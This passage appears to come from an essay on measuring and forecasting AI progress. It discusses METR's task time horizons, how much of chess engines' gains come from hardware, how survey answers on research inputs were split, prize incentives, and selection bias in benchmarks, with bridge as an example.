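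General models beat every finalist at a programming contest in 2026, while robot policies still failed most of their attempts at simulated chores. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects time horizons for economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. But its tests mostly cover software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the seven-month doubling time since 2019 in its January 2026 update can't show whether progress in driving or housework has sped up.

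The length of a task can also be a poor guide to its difficulty. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its score wouldn't fall below 50% until the videos were more than 1,000 minutes long. METR suspects the decline is slow because answering a question about a longer video doesn't take many more steps. A longer programming task does take more steps, and each one is another chance to fail.

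### Hardware, effort, prizes and the choice of tasks

The date when machines pass people at a task also depends on when fast computers became available. A forum post, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, estimates that hardware accounts for 30% to 50% of chess engines' recent rating gains, and better algorithms for the rest. The tests used fast games, so the shares might differ in slower ones.

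Faster hardware and task structure can together explain when machines pass people. If computing power grows steadily, machines will pass people sooner in games that need less of it. But faster hardware helps programs much more in some games than in others. By the formula for looking ahead, a computer 1,000 times as fast can search about 13 moves further in draughts, four in chess and two or three in Go. Without new methods, Go programs would have gained little from 20 years of faster chips.

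Research effort is harder to measure. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade if any one of five inputs had been halved. On average, the researchers thought a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress the most, and less researcher effort or less progress in algorithms the least. But they considered all five important, and their answers varied widely. Many answered that halving an input would have made no difference or stopped progress completely, which suggests some misunderstood the question.

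Prizes attract effort, but they don't seem to have determined when machines passed people at chess and Go. Deep Blue's builders won the $100,000 Fredkin Prize for beating the world chess champion. The Taiwanese businessman Ing Chang-ki offered more than a million dollars for a Go program that could beat a young professional, but the offer expired in 2000, when programs were still far too weak to win it. Go had the larger prize, yet machines passed people at chess first, which is some evidence that Go was harder for the methods of the time.

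A more serious problem is that researchers tend to choose tasks where they expect to succeed. METR acknowledges that benchmarks may come from areas where progress was likely in the months after publication. Management and nursing are two of the most common well-paid jobs in the United States, but the benchmarks hardly test the main skills of either.

The list of twelve tasks has the same bias, since it consists almost entirely of famous victories. Bridge would have fit the pattern less well. It has exact rules and automatic scoring, and researchers have worked on it for decades. But when the program NooK beat eight champions in 2022, the match left out the bidding, in which partners exchange information about their hidden hands through a small set of permitted calls.
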